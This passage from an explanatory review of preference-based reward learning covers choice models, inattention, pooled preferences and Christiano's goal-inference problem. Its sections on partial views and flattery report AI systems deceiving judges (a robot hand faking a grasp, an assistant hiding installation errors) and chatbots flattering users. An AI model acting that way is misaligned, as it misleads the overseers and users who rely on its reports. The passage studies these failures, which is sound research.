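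The summed-reward model did this well only because the researchers had added special pairs. In their first 1,437 comparisons, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers could not show whether an extra move was good or bad. With these comparisons, the summed-reward model scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The researchers then added clips in which the van finishes early, and told the program that nothing after the end earns any reward. A pair with one move in one clip and three in the other shows whether each move lowers the reward. When the researchers removed only these added pairs from the full set, the summed-reward model's score fell back to −12.7.

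This repair also assumes that people count the time after the end as worth nothing. They may not if finishing a delivery frees the van to make another one.

The regret model had a moderate advantage in simulations, where each model learned from answers that a program had generated using that same model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 of 100 random maps, compared with 73 for summed reward. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. When the clips had 20 moves instead of three and the answers contained no errors, the two models did about equally well.

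The regret model is much harder to use, because the program can't calculate a clip's regret without knowing the best policy, which changes whenever the reward function does. In principle, the program would have to solve the whole task again at every training step. Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing 70 policies in advance and using the best of them as an approximation. That was practical for a van and a reward function with six weights, but they hadn't tried it with neural networks.

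### Why the wrong assumption often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why so many systems built on summed reward have worked, if people in fact judge by regret. The summed-reward and regret models both score a clip by adding up one number per step, and the program finds the numbers that best fit people's answers, whatever those numbers represent. If the answers come from regret, the program learns the negative of each step's regret, called the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and below 0 for every other action. The program then treats these numbers as rewards.

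As long as the numbers are exact, the mistake leaves the best policies the same as under the real reward function. No action earns more than 0, and the agent can get 0 at every step by always choosing the best action, so it can't gain by accepting a loss now for a reward later.

In the plate example, the written reward gave the robot points for putting the same plate in the sink again and again. If people's answers reflect how good each move is, taking a plate out of the sink scores below 0 and putting it back scores 0, so repeating the two moves loses points.

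Such a reward is also easy to learn from, since the agent only has to look one step ahead. In simulations, agents learned faster from the inferred reward than from the real reward function. This might help to explain why contractors' answers worked so well in Enduro, since someone judging the driving rather than the score would reward progress towards passing a car.

In practice, the learned numbers are only approximate, and people's comparisons still don't determine their overall level. If the best action in each situation comes out slightly above 0, an agent can collect points forever by going in circles, so it will avoid finishing the task. If going in circles always loses points, it will try to finish as soon as possible, even in a task where it should keep going.

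Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs. The first was to treat them as rewards and train an agent on them. The second was to take the action with the highest number in each situation, which is the right choice under the regret model and needs no further training. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these, whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points predicted which method did better. Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task moved the level closer to 0 but didn't fully correct it. They concluded that the wrong assumption isn't ruinous on average, but that it often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

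The difference between the models mostly disappears for chatbots, because developers usually treat each reply as a complete task with a single step. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely without accounting for the rest of the conversation. The best reply is the one with the highest score, whether the score represents a reward or the quality of a decision, so the code would be the same.

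The justification for ignoring the rest of the conversation depends on whether the number is a reward or a measure of a decision's quality. If it is a reward, a chatbot should presumably care about the rewards of later replies too, and developers haven't given a reason for ignoring them. Comparisons of single replies can't supply one because they contain no information about how much later rewards should count. If the number measures the quality of a decision, the person comparing the replies has already taken later effects into account. For example, a clarifying question doesn't solve the user's problem, but someone may still prefer it to a hasty answer because they expect it to lead to a better answer later. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone had already made the same argument about trainers' praise.

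The choice of model would matter again if developers trained a chatbot on its total reward over a whole conversation. They would then need an actual reward function, and they couldn't infer one under the usual assumption if people had made their comparisons by regret.

### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also try to influence people to choose the way a preference model assumes they do, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this, again using the delivery van. In each experiment, they steered one group towards summed reward and another towards regret, and left a control group alone.

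In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, without telling participants to use it. This shows how far people's answers can shift, though it isn't possible in real training, where nobody knows the reward function yet. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two and choose by it, with practice questions and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

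The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model. The third row is from a follow-up in which participants learned the rule with the van and then compared clips of a spaceship, with a different map and different rewards.

| Intervention | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
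| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49 → 75 | 56 → 76 |
| Training | 10 | 54 → 76 | 69 → 75 |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60 → 86 | 73 → 73 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 55 → 65 | 70 → 69 |

In all four control groups, people's answers matched regret more often than summed reward. This result, from new participants, supports the earlier study. It also left less room to push people further towards regret.

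Showing people the numbers worked for both models, and so did training them. Training in summed reward carried over to the spaceship, but training in regret didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, because regret is harder to calculate and they had to learn two sets of rules. Those trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. They also rated their agreement with the rule they had been taught at 6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the summed-reward group. People apparently find regret the more sensible way to judge but struggle to calculate it explicitly, so the researchers suggest teaching it as an intuition instead.

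Changing the question had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for summed reward. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, none of the new questions significantly moved people towards its intended model. One question was meant to make people consider both the rewards and the van's final position, but it pushed them towards the regret model instead.

Answers that fit the model better usually led to better reward functions too. The exception was people trained in summed reward, who followed the rule well but whose answers produced comparatively poor reward functions. The likely reason is the unsettled constant, which leaves the goal open even when people follow the rule, if their answers are taken at face value. The results improved when the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached its destination early, with answers supplied by a program.

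The smaller experiments deserve some caution. Each group had only nine or ten people, so a few unusual participants could affect the results. The statistical tests also treated each of the several hundred answers as a separate observation. In the question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants, mostly or entirely because they had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention.

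Still, if wording can shift answers, a model of how people choose should include the instructions they were given. The 2017 team told its contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, which is close to the question about immediate outcomes. The contractors' answers may therefore have followed summed reward more closely than those of the people who judged the van.

### Differences that people don't notice

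Summed reward and regret models both treat evenly split answers as a sign that two clips are about equally good. But people may also split evenly because they missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, a person in a hurry might not notice that a chatbot's fluent reply is subtly misleading.

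In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one option to another is

*η* + *β* × (difference in value)

Here the difference in value is the one the person would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier *β* measures how much that difference affects the choice, and *η* is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the left-hand option or the better formatted one. The Bradley-Terry model still finds the right ranking if *β* is the same for every pair and *η* is 0, but it may not if *β* varies from pair to pair.

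Suppose reply A is a long, correct proof, B is a shorter correct proof that is slightly worse, and C is a long proof with a mistake. The mistake in C is hard to find when people compare it with A, so only 60 percent prefer A to C. The mistake is obvious when they compare C with the shorter proof, and 88 percent prefer B to C. If 60 percent also prefer A to B, then the majority prefers the better reply in all three comparisons.

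The Bradley-Terry model still ranks B first. When people compare every pair equally often, it ranks options by total wins. Out of 200 comparisons each, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. More answers in the same proportions would only increase the model's statistical confidence in the wrong ranking. The percentages come from Xing's example, which doesn't include a scenario.

More data can't separate the three parts of the formula either. Whatever values the options are assigned, some set of default tendencies will make those values fit the answers. Even if *β* is known and there is no default tendency, low attention increases the number of answers needed. Halving *β* roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which option is better, and when *β* is 0, no number is enough. Xing proposes helping people notice more, for instance by giving them more time or assistance, instead of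 collecting more answers.

Xing also looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single score, so the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C. The three-proof example breaks this rule, because the figures for A over B and B over C imply that 92 percent should prefer A to C, which doesn't match the example's figure for that pair. Among 15,001 votes on 32 language models, mismatches of this kind made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent, and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred.

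This is evidence against a single score for each model, but not strong evidence for limited attention. The votes come from many people asking about different things, and pooling them can produce the same pattern. The mismatch was also small, and a single score per model predicted the votes almost as well as possible.

A small mismatch isn't reassuring, however, because the test detects only inattention that varies irregularly between pairs. If people consistently favour concise replies or familiar formats, the odds will still multiply as they should, so the Bradley-Terry model would fit the answers perfectly. The reward model would then learn to reward those features.

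## When people's judgements depart from their values

Suppose the choice model is exactly right and the reward model predicts every answer a person would give. Training then produces an agent that does whatever people pick when they compare clips. Whether people want the agent to do that depends on why they gave those answers.

### When people can't see enough

In 2017, OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the judges to be grasping it.

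On a flat screen, a robot hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so people had no reason to prefer the real grasp, even if they never pressed a wrong key. The robot didn't need to intend to deceive them either, because training strengthens whatever people mark as better, and hovering in the right place is presumably easier to discover than grasping. In Pong, new comparisons corrected the reward model's mistakes, but they can't correct this one because every new clip comes from the same camera.

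OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. But someone first had to notice the trick and work out which information was missing. This is harder when a chatbot searches the web or runs software in the background.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens in general when people judge from partial views. In their model, a person sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to pick the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief. The standard algorithm assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns how good a clip looks:

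apparent reward = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*)

Here *o* is what the person saw, and the sum runs over every possible course of events *s*. *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability the person gives to *s* after seeing *o*, and *G*(*s*) is the real total reward of *s*.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while its user sees only the log. The assistant can install the software normally, and any error will appear in the log. It can also use a command that hides errors, or skip the job. When the log is empty, the user can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation.

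Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 and a skipped installation 0. A trusting user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an empty log hides a failure, so they value it at 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7. A suspicious user puts the chance at 90 percent and values the same log at −6.3. The table shows the average value of each option in two cases.

| What the assistant does | Real value, 50% chance of success | How it looks to a trusting user | Real value, 10% chance of success | How it looks to a suspicious user |
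|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 | −5.7 | −5.07 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −6.3 |

In the first case, training on the trusting user's answers teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though this is actually its worst option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the second case, the assistant should skip the installation because it will probably fail, but an empty log looks so bad to the suspicious user that the assistant tries anyway. They call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a better impression. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

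They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse. A policy's apparent reward minus its real reward equals the amount by which people overestimate it minus the amount by which they underestimate it. This difference is larger for the trained policy than for the best policy, because the trained policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower real one. People must therefore overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes unlimited answers and a judge who always sees the same thing when the same thing happens.

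If the program had information about what people saw and believed, it could allow for this. Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four small cases, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they gave to the program. The corrected algorithm found the best behaviour in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The standard algorithm did not find it in any.

In the case that failed, people's answers don't contain enough information to determine the reward function. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two outcomes. A reward function that gives a huge bonus for using the command fits them just as well. Without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. But outside toy problems, it is hard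 to say what a person believes about a log of several thousand lines, and they probably have no belief about most of it.

It may be easier to give people more evidence, which helps those who would judge well if they had the facts. Developers could combine a few expensive judgements by people who have checked everything with many cheap ones by people who haven't. They could also let people question the AI about what it did, but this helps only if it answers truthfully. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described getting truthful answers as an unsolved problem.

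### Approving of flattery

Even with full information, people may approve of something that isn't good for them. Chatbots, for example, tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is and how it affects people. They tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 percent more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The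 models also endorsed 47 percent of the actions in a set of harmful plans, which included forging a former supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table compares people who got endorsing replies with those who got critical ones.

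| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on such ratings would correctly learn that people prefer flattery, and a chatbot trained with that reward model would flatter them more.

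These participants may not have wanted flattery. Many described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they apparently valued an impartial opinion and thought they had received one. But replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't weaken its effect on them.

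The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more confident and how much from criticism making them less so. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and being less willing to apologise isn't a harm if the participant was in the right. Each participant also rated only one kind of reply. Someone comparing both kinds side by side might notice what the flattering one leaves out.

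In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made this worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

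OpenAI's tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

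OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In this case, the written rule reflected what the company wanted better than users' clicks did, and presumably also what most users would want if they thought about it.

In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking people later how things turned out is a sensible response to flattery, because someone who followed bad advice may regret it after a month. It might also expose some hidden failures, such as software that turns out not to work. But the answers arrive slowly and depend on much besides the chatbot, and a person who never apologised may still be satisfied a month later. OpenAI was describing a plan, so its statement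 is no evidence that the remedy works.

### Answers without a settled view

People sometimes have no view about the options they are asked to compare. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

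Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers collect non-attitudes too. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same reply to the same message more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 4 as signs of confusion or carelessness, and 1 as a real view that hadn't yet settled.

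They classed the other 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the person may have noticed a different side of it each time.

The classification depends on how the researchers interpret each case. A person who gives a greeting three different scores may have no view of greetings, or may just be clicking to finish the job. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks.

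A second data set, PluriHarms, shows how much wording can matter. One hundred people rated how harmful various requests were, including three pairs of requests with essentially the same meaning but different wording. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these requests, 17 percent differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown.

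Psychologists have long known that the form of a question can change the answer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A reward function learned from these people's choices would give the safer bet a higher reward, while one learned from their prices would give the riskier bet a higher reward. No single reward function fits both the choices and the prices, and asking the same people more questions wouldn't show which ranking was right.

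People can make sensible comparisons between options even when the amounts they would pay depend partly on an irrelevant number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered considerably more, but nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines. Later replications of this kind of experiment have generally found that the number has a smaller effect.

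This partly supports using comparisons instead of scores. PRISM and PluriHarms both use scores, so their inconsistencies may overstate the problem for comparisons. Many judgements are also stable. In PRISM, people's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by less than 15 points about 80 percent of the time, and in PluriHarms, 71 percent of ratings for equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are probably sound, especially when one reply is clearly better. They expect more problems when people judge qualities such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

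Ghafouri and colleagues found that errors in inconsistent answers may not average out, although the usual defence of such answers is that they do. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers haven't shown that leaving these people out produces a better reward model.

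Developers can look for non-attitudes by repeating some questions, rewording others and changing the order of the options. They can then give unstable answers less weight. These checks wouldn't detect a bias towards flattery, because a person may prefer the flattering reply every time. They also wouldn't show that two people understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as comforting, if each is consistent.

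Giving people more time to think might also help those who have a view but haven't considered how it applies to the case. Someone with no view would probably use the time to construct one, and it might still depend on the wording. The 2017 contractors spent a few seconds on each answer, which was plenty for seeing which robot had moved further to the right but would be very little for judging controversial advice.

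### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

People may also choose differently because they know how their answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

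The first experiment recruited 217 people, each of whom responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told about half of them that their responses would train an AI that they would play against in a later session. These participants rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others. They might have been trying to earn more in the later session, so the second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group whose AI would play only against other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves.

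In five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) again found that people changed their behaviour to train an AI to be fair. Those who had trained an AI kept behaving this way in a second session, even though the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

It isn't obvious which of these choices a program should learn from. The training sessions would mislead a program that has to predict what people do when they play for money, but they may be the better source for one that has to make proposals people would endorse. A player who accepts $2 out of $10 may still think the offer was unfair, and has a reason to show it when teaching an AI.

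However, the participants may not have been teaching anything. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's report on the work, Kool warned that the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives, and that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested how much people deliberate. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. They could have earned more, both during training and later, by accepting low offers, which would have taught the AI to accept them too. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they were following intuition.

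In the 2023 experiments, participants training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, while the control group didn't, so some of the effect might come from feeling watched. Participants received only 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, which meant that rejecting an unfair offer cost them at most 15 cents. It is unclear whether people would change their behaviour as much in other tasks or with more money at stake.

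More evidence or more time wouldn't remove this effect. Developers could collect some choices from people who don't know what the choices are for, but this would raise questions of consent. They could also state more clearly whether people should answer as users or as teachers. Participants in these experiments knew that their choices would train an AI but not what it would learn from them, so each had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

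### Pooling different people's answers

Even if everyone answers sincerely and has a stable view, combining their answers can produce a reward function that matches no one's view. Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people, without including data on who gave which answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total and lose 1 point when a reply mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 20 points because they couldn't afford college without it. Mentioning the grant then gains users an average of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But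 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent two groups with opposite preferences. When 80% of the answers favour the reply without the grant, the model treats this as a mild preference shared by everyone. It scores that reply higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and treats the poorer students' answers as mistakes.

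As in the three-proof example, the reward model ranks options by total wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this also holds for the pooled answers of people who disagree, given unlimited answers about every pair. Suppose 100 people each compare every pair of three replies, A, B and C, and their rankings are as follows.

| People | Best | Second | Worst |
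|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. B therefore has 110 wins, A has 105 and C has 85, so the reward model ranks B first, A second and C last. None of the 100 people has this ranking, and 65 of them prefer A to B. If the developers had left out C, the reward model would have put A first, so the order of A and B depends on which other replies are in the data.

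This rule also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 10 of the 40 people who like A best claim to prefer C to B. B's total then falls to 100 and C's rises to 95, so A comes first with 105. In the ultimatum game, people gave up money to influence what an AI would learn, so some might well misreport their preferences if they understood how the training worked.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by their average value if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every reply. The ranking can be wrong when some replies matter far more to some people than to others, because a comparison doesn't record how much a person cares. They proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. They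 also don't think the average is always the right target, since it can give a great deal of power to a small group with extreme preferences.

Their remedy is to model the disagreement. For each reply, the reward model estimates an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, which shows how widely people's scores for that reply vary. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

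Φ( (*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ²) )

*μ*ᵦ and *σ*ᵦ belong to reply *b*, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. If *a* leads by 1 point and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts a 92 percent chance that *a* is preferred. If one spread is 3 instead, the chance falls to 63 percent. The model can therefore represent an evenly split vote as disagreement, without scoring the two replies as about equally good.

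Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two instructions. In half of them, people picked the more helpful reply, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher in 25 percent of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32 percent of cases when it used average scores, but in only 13 percent when the researchers scored each reply by a pessimistic estimate from the low end of its range. That version picked the more helpful reply to ordinary requests 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary reward model.

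The pessimistic score helped because it penalised replies that were good by one standard and bad by the other. But avoiding whatever people disagree about isn't always wise, and could stop a chatbot from mentioning the grant. In that case, developers might do better to ask students about their family's income and give the answer to the reward model, which could then score the same reply differently for different students.

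## The easy goal inference problem

Many of the failures described so far look like shortages of information or time. People saw too few clips, saw them from the wrong angle, or spent four seconds on a question that deserved an hour. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, had already posed a problem that removes all these shortages to test whether a program with enough data about a person, and a powerful enough computer, could work out what that person wants.

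### The problem stated exactly

In what Christiano called the easy goal inference problem, a program is given unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, written out as a table. Each row pairs one possible history of what the person has seen and heard with what they would do next. From this table, the program has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

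Nobody could compile such a table. Even if a person could make only ten different observations at each step, sequences of twenty steps would require 10²⁰ rows. Most rows also describe things that will never happen to the person. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explains that getting this kind of data would involve putting someone in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with fake memories of their life so far, and recording what they do.

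The problem is easy only by comparison with the real one. The program never has to predict how the person would behave in a new situation, so it can't go wrong for lack of clips, as the Pong agent did. It has all the time it needs, and its answer can be approximate and doesn't have to be a reward function. But it must still infer what a person wants from what they do, and Christiano thought this step was hard even by itself.

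"The easy goal inference problem is still hard" first appeared in 2015 on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Christiano republished it on 3 November 2018 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, as part of a value learning series that Shah put together.

Christiano described the problem as wide open, with very little progress on the general case. He thought it would still be very tough even if the person were replaced by one making simple decisions in a toy universe. He thought cognitive science might produce an answer, but was much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. Ordinary progress in AI would probably produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts, so he wanted to know what else would be needed to keep such systems under control.

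### Why a perfect model of behaviour isn't enough

Christiano thought that building machines that watch people, infer what they want and help them get it was a particularly promising approach, partly because researchers could start right away. But he thought it rested on the optimistic assumption that a person can be modelled as an imperfect rational agent whose real values can be extracted.

A program that follows the table can only do what the person would have done. If it has the table of a weak chess player, it will play just as badly and lose in the same ways. In most of machine learning, a better model is one that predicts more accurately, but the table already predicts the person perfectly, so the program can't be improved this way.

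To play better on her behalf, the program has to treat winning as her goal and her losing moves as mistakes. Any machine meant to pursue a person's goals better than the person does must likewise treat some of their behaviour as evidence of what they want and the rest as error. The rule for telling these apart is called an error model, or a mistake model in Shah's posts.

The goal a program infers therefore depends on its error model, meaning its assumptions about how the person's choices depart from what they want. Two programs with the same table of the person's choices but different error models can pursue opposite goals, even though both predict the person perfectly. Comparing predictive accuracy, the usual way to choose between models, can't settle which of the two to use.

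The error models in use were very simple. Some assumed random noise in the record of what an expert did, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to the second type, and the 2017 team's allowance for random answers made it only slightly more complicated. Christiano objected that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He thought any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they talk about what they want. He expected describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

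A program that imitates a person can perform above that person's usual level, which weakens one step in this argument. The table includes the move the chess player would make after studying the position for ten years, and the program could play that move. In the discussion of the republished post, Christiano said he preferred to use a person's policy to guide a process of deliberation, and was pessimistic about extracting hidden values from the policy. But the result depends on how the person spends the ten years. This hardly matters for a chess move, as long as she studies chess. For a question such as how to run a country, somebody has to decide which ways of spending those years count as reflection and which as indoctrination, and that again requires judging which of her conclusions are errors.

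### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Consider a woman who smokes twenty cigarettes a day and tells anyone who asks that she wants to quit. Here are three accounts of her:

- She wants to quit. Craving gets the better of her, so the error is in what she does.
- She wants to smoke. She says what other people approve of, and half believes it, so the error is in what she says.
- She wants a cigarette when she craves one, and wants to quit when she thinks about her health. She makes no error.

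All three fit whatever she does, as a few rows of her table illustrate.

| What happens | She wants to quit | She wants to smoke | Her wants change |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lights a cigarette after dinner | Craving wins | She does what she wants | She craves it, so she wants it |
| Her doctor asks if she wants to quit, and she says yes | She tells the truth | She says what the doctor hopes to hear | The question makes her think of her health |
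| She buys nicotine patches on Monday and has stopped using them by Friday | She tries and fails | Buying them helps her to feel respectable | She wanted them on Monday but not on Friday |

Each of these explanations can be made exact, even if it sounds like an excuse. We start with what the woman supposedly wants, work out what would serve it best in every row, and record any difference from what she actually does as an error. Because the errors are calculated from the table, the want and the errors together reproduce it perfectly. The proof in the next section uses the same method.

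A machine that tried to help her would behave differently under each account. Under the first, it would help her quit, perhaps even by hiding her cigarettes. Under the second, it would buy them for her and stop raising the subject. Under the third, it would have to choose which of her moods to serve, and it couldn't use the table to decide.

Asking her would not settle which account is right, because the table covers every sequence of observations, including those that end in a question, and so already contains her answer to anything anyone could ask. Suppose a close friend asks in confidence whether she really means it, and she says yes. All three accounts can explain that answer. Under the first she is being honest, under the second she has fooled herself as well, and under the third the friend has made her think about her health again.

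A program could trust what she says over what she does, but that would also be an error model. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed a more careful version. The AI would first ask people how they want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk, and then learn their values only from lives of that sort. Shah replied that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most error models and possibly good enough, but it could still be wrong. The commenter agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

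*New year, new research agenda post*, from January 2022, describes a plan to take into account how people want to be modelled. The smoker might say that she wants machines to treat her smoking as a weakness. Respecting this seems reasonable, and it would favour the first account. However, the program needs some way of interpreting her before it can tell how she wants to be interpreted, and if she tends to say what others approve of, she may well do so here too.

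A preference for simple explanations doesn't obviously help either. If the program picks the account with the fewest errors, it will choose the third, which has none. The same rule applied to everybody would imply that people always want whatever they are doing, so the program would be back to imitating them.

Most people would probably pick the first account, and they may well be right. They know what craving feels like, or have met former smokers who are glad they stopped. But this knowledge comes from outside the smoker's table. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah said he wasn't sure why people infer each other's goals so well when behaviour allows so many interpretations. A commenter suggested that people use their own minds to simulate others, which works because human brains are so similar. If so, people have a built-in model of human error and don't have to choose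 one by how well it predicts behaviour.

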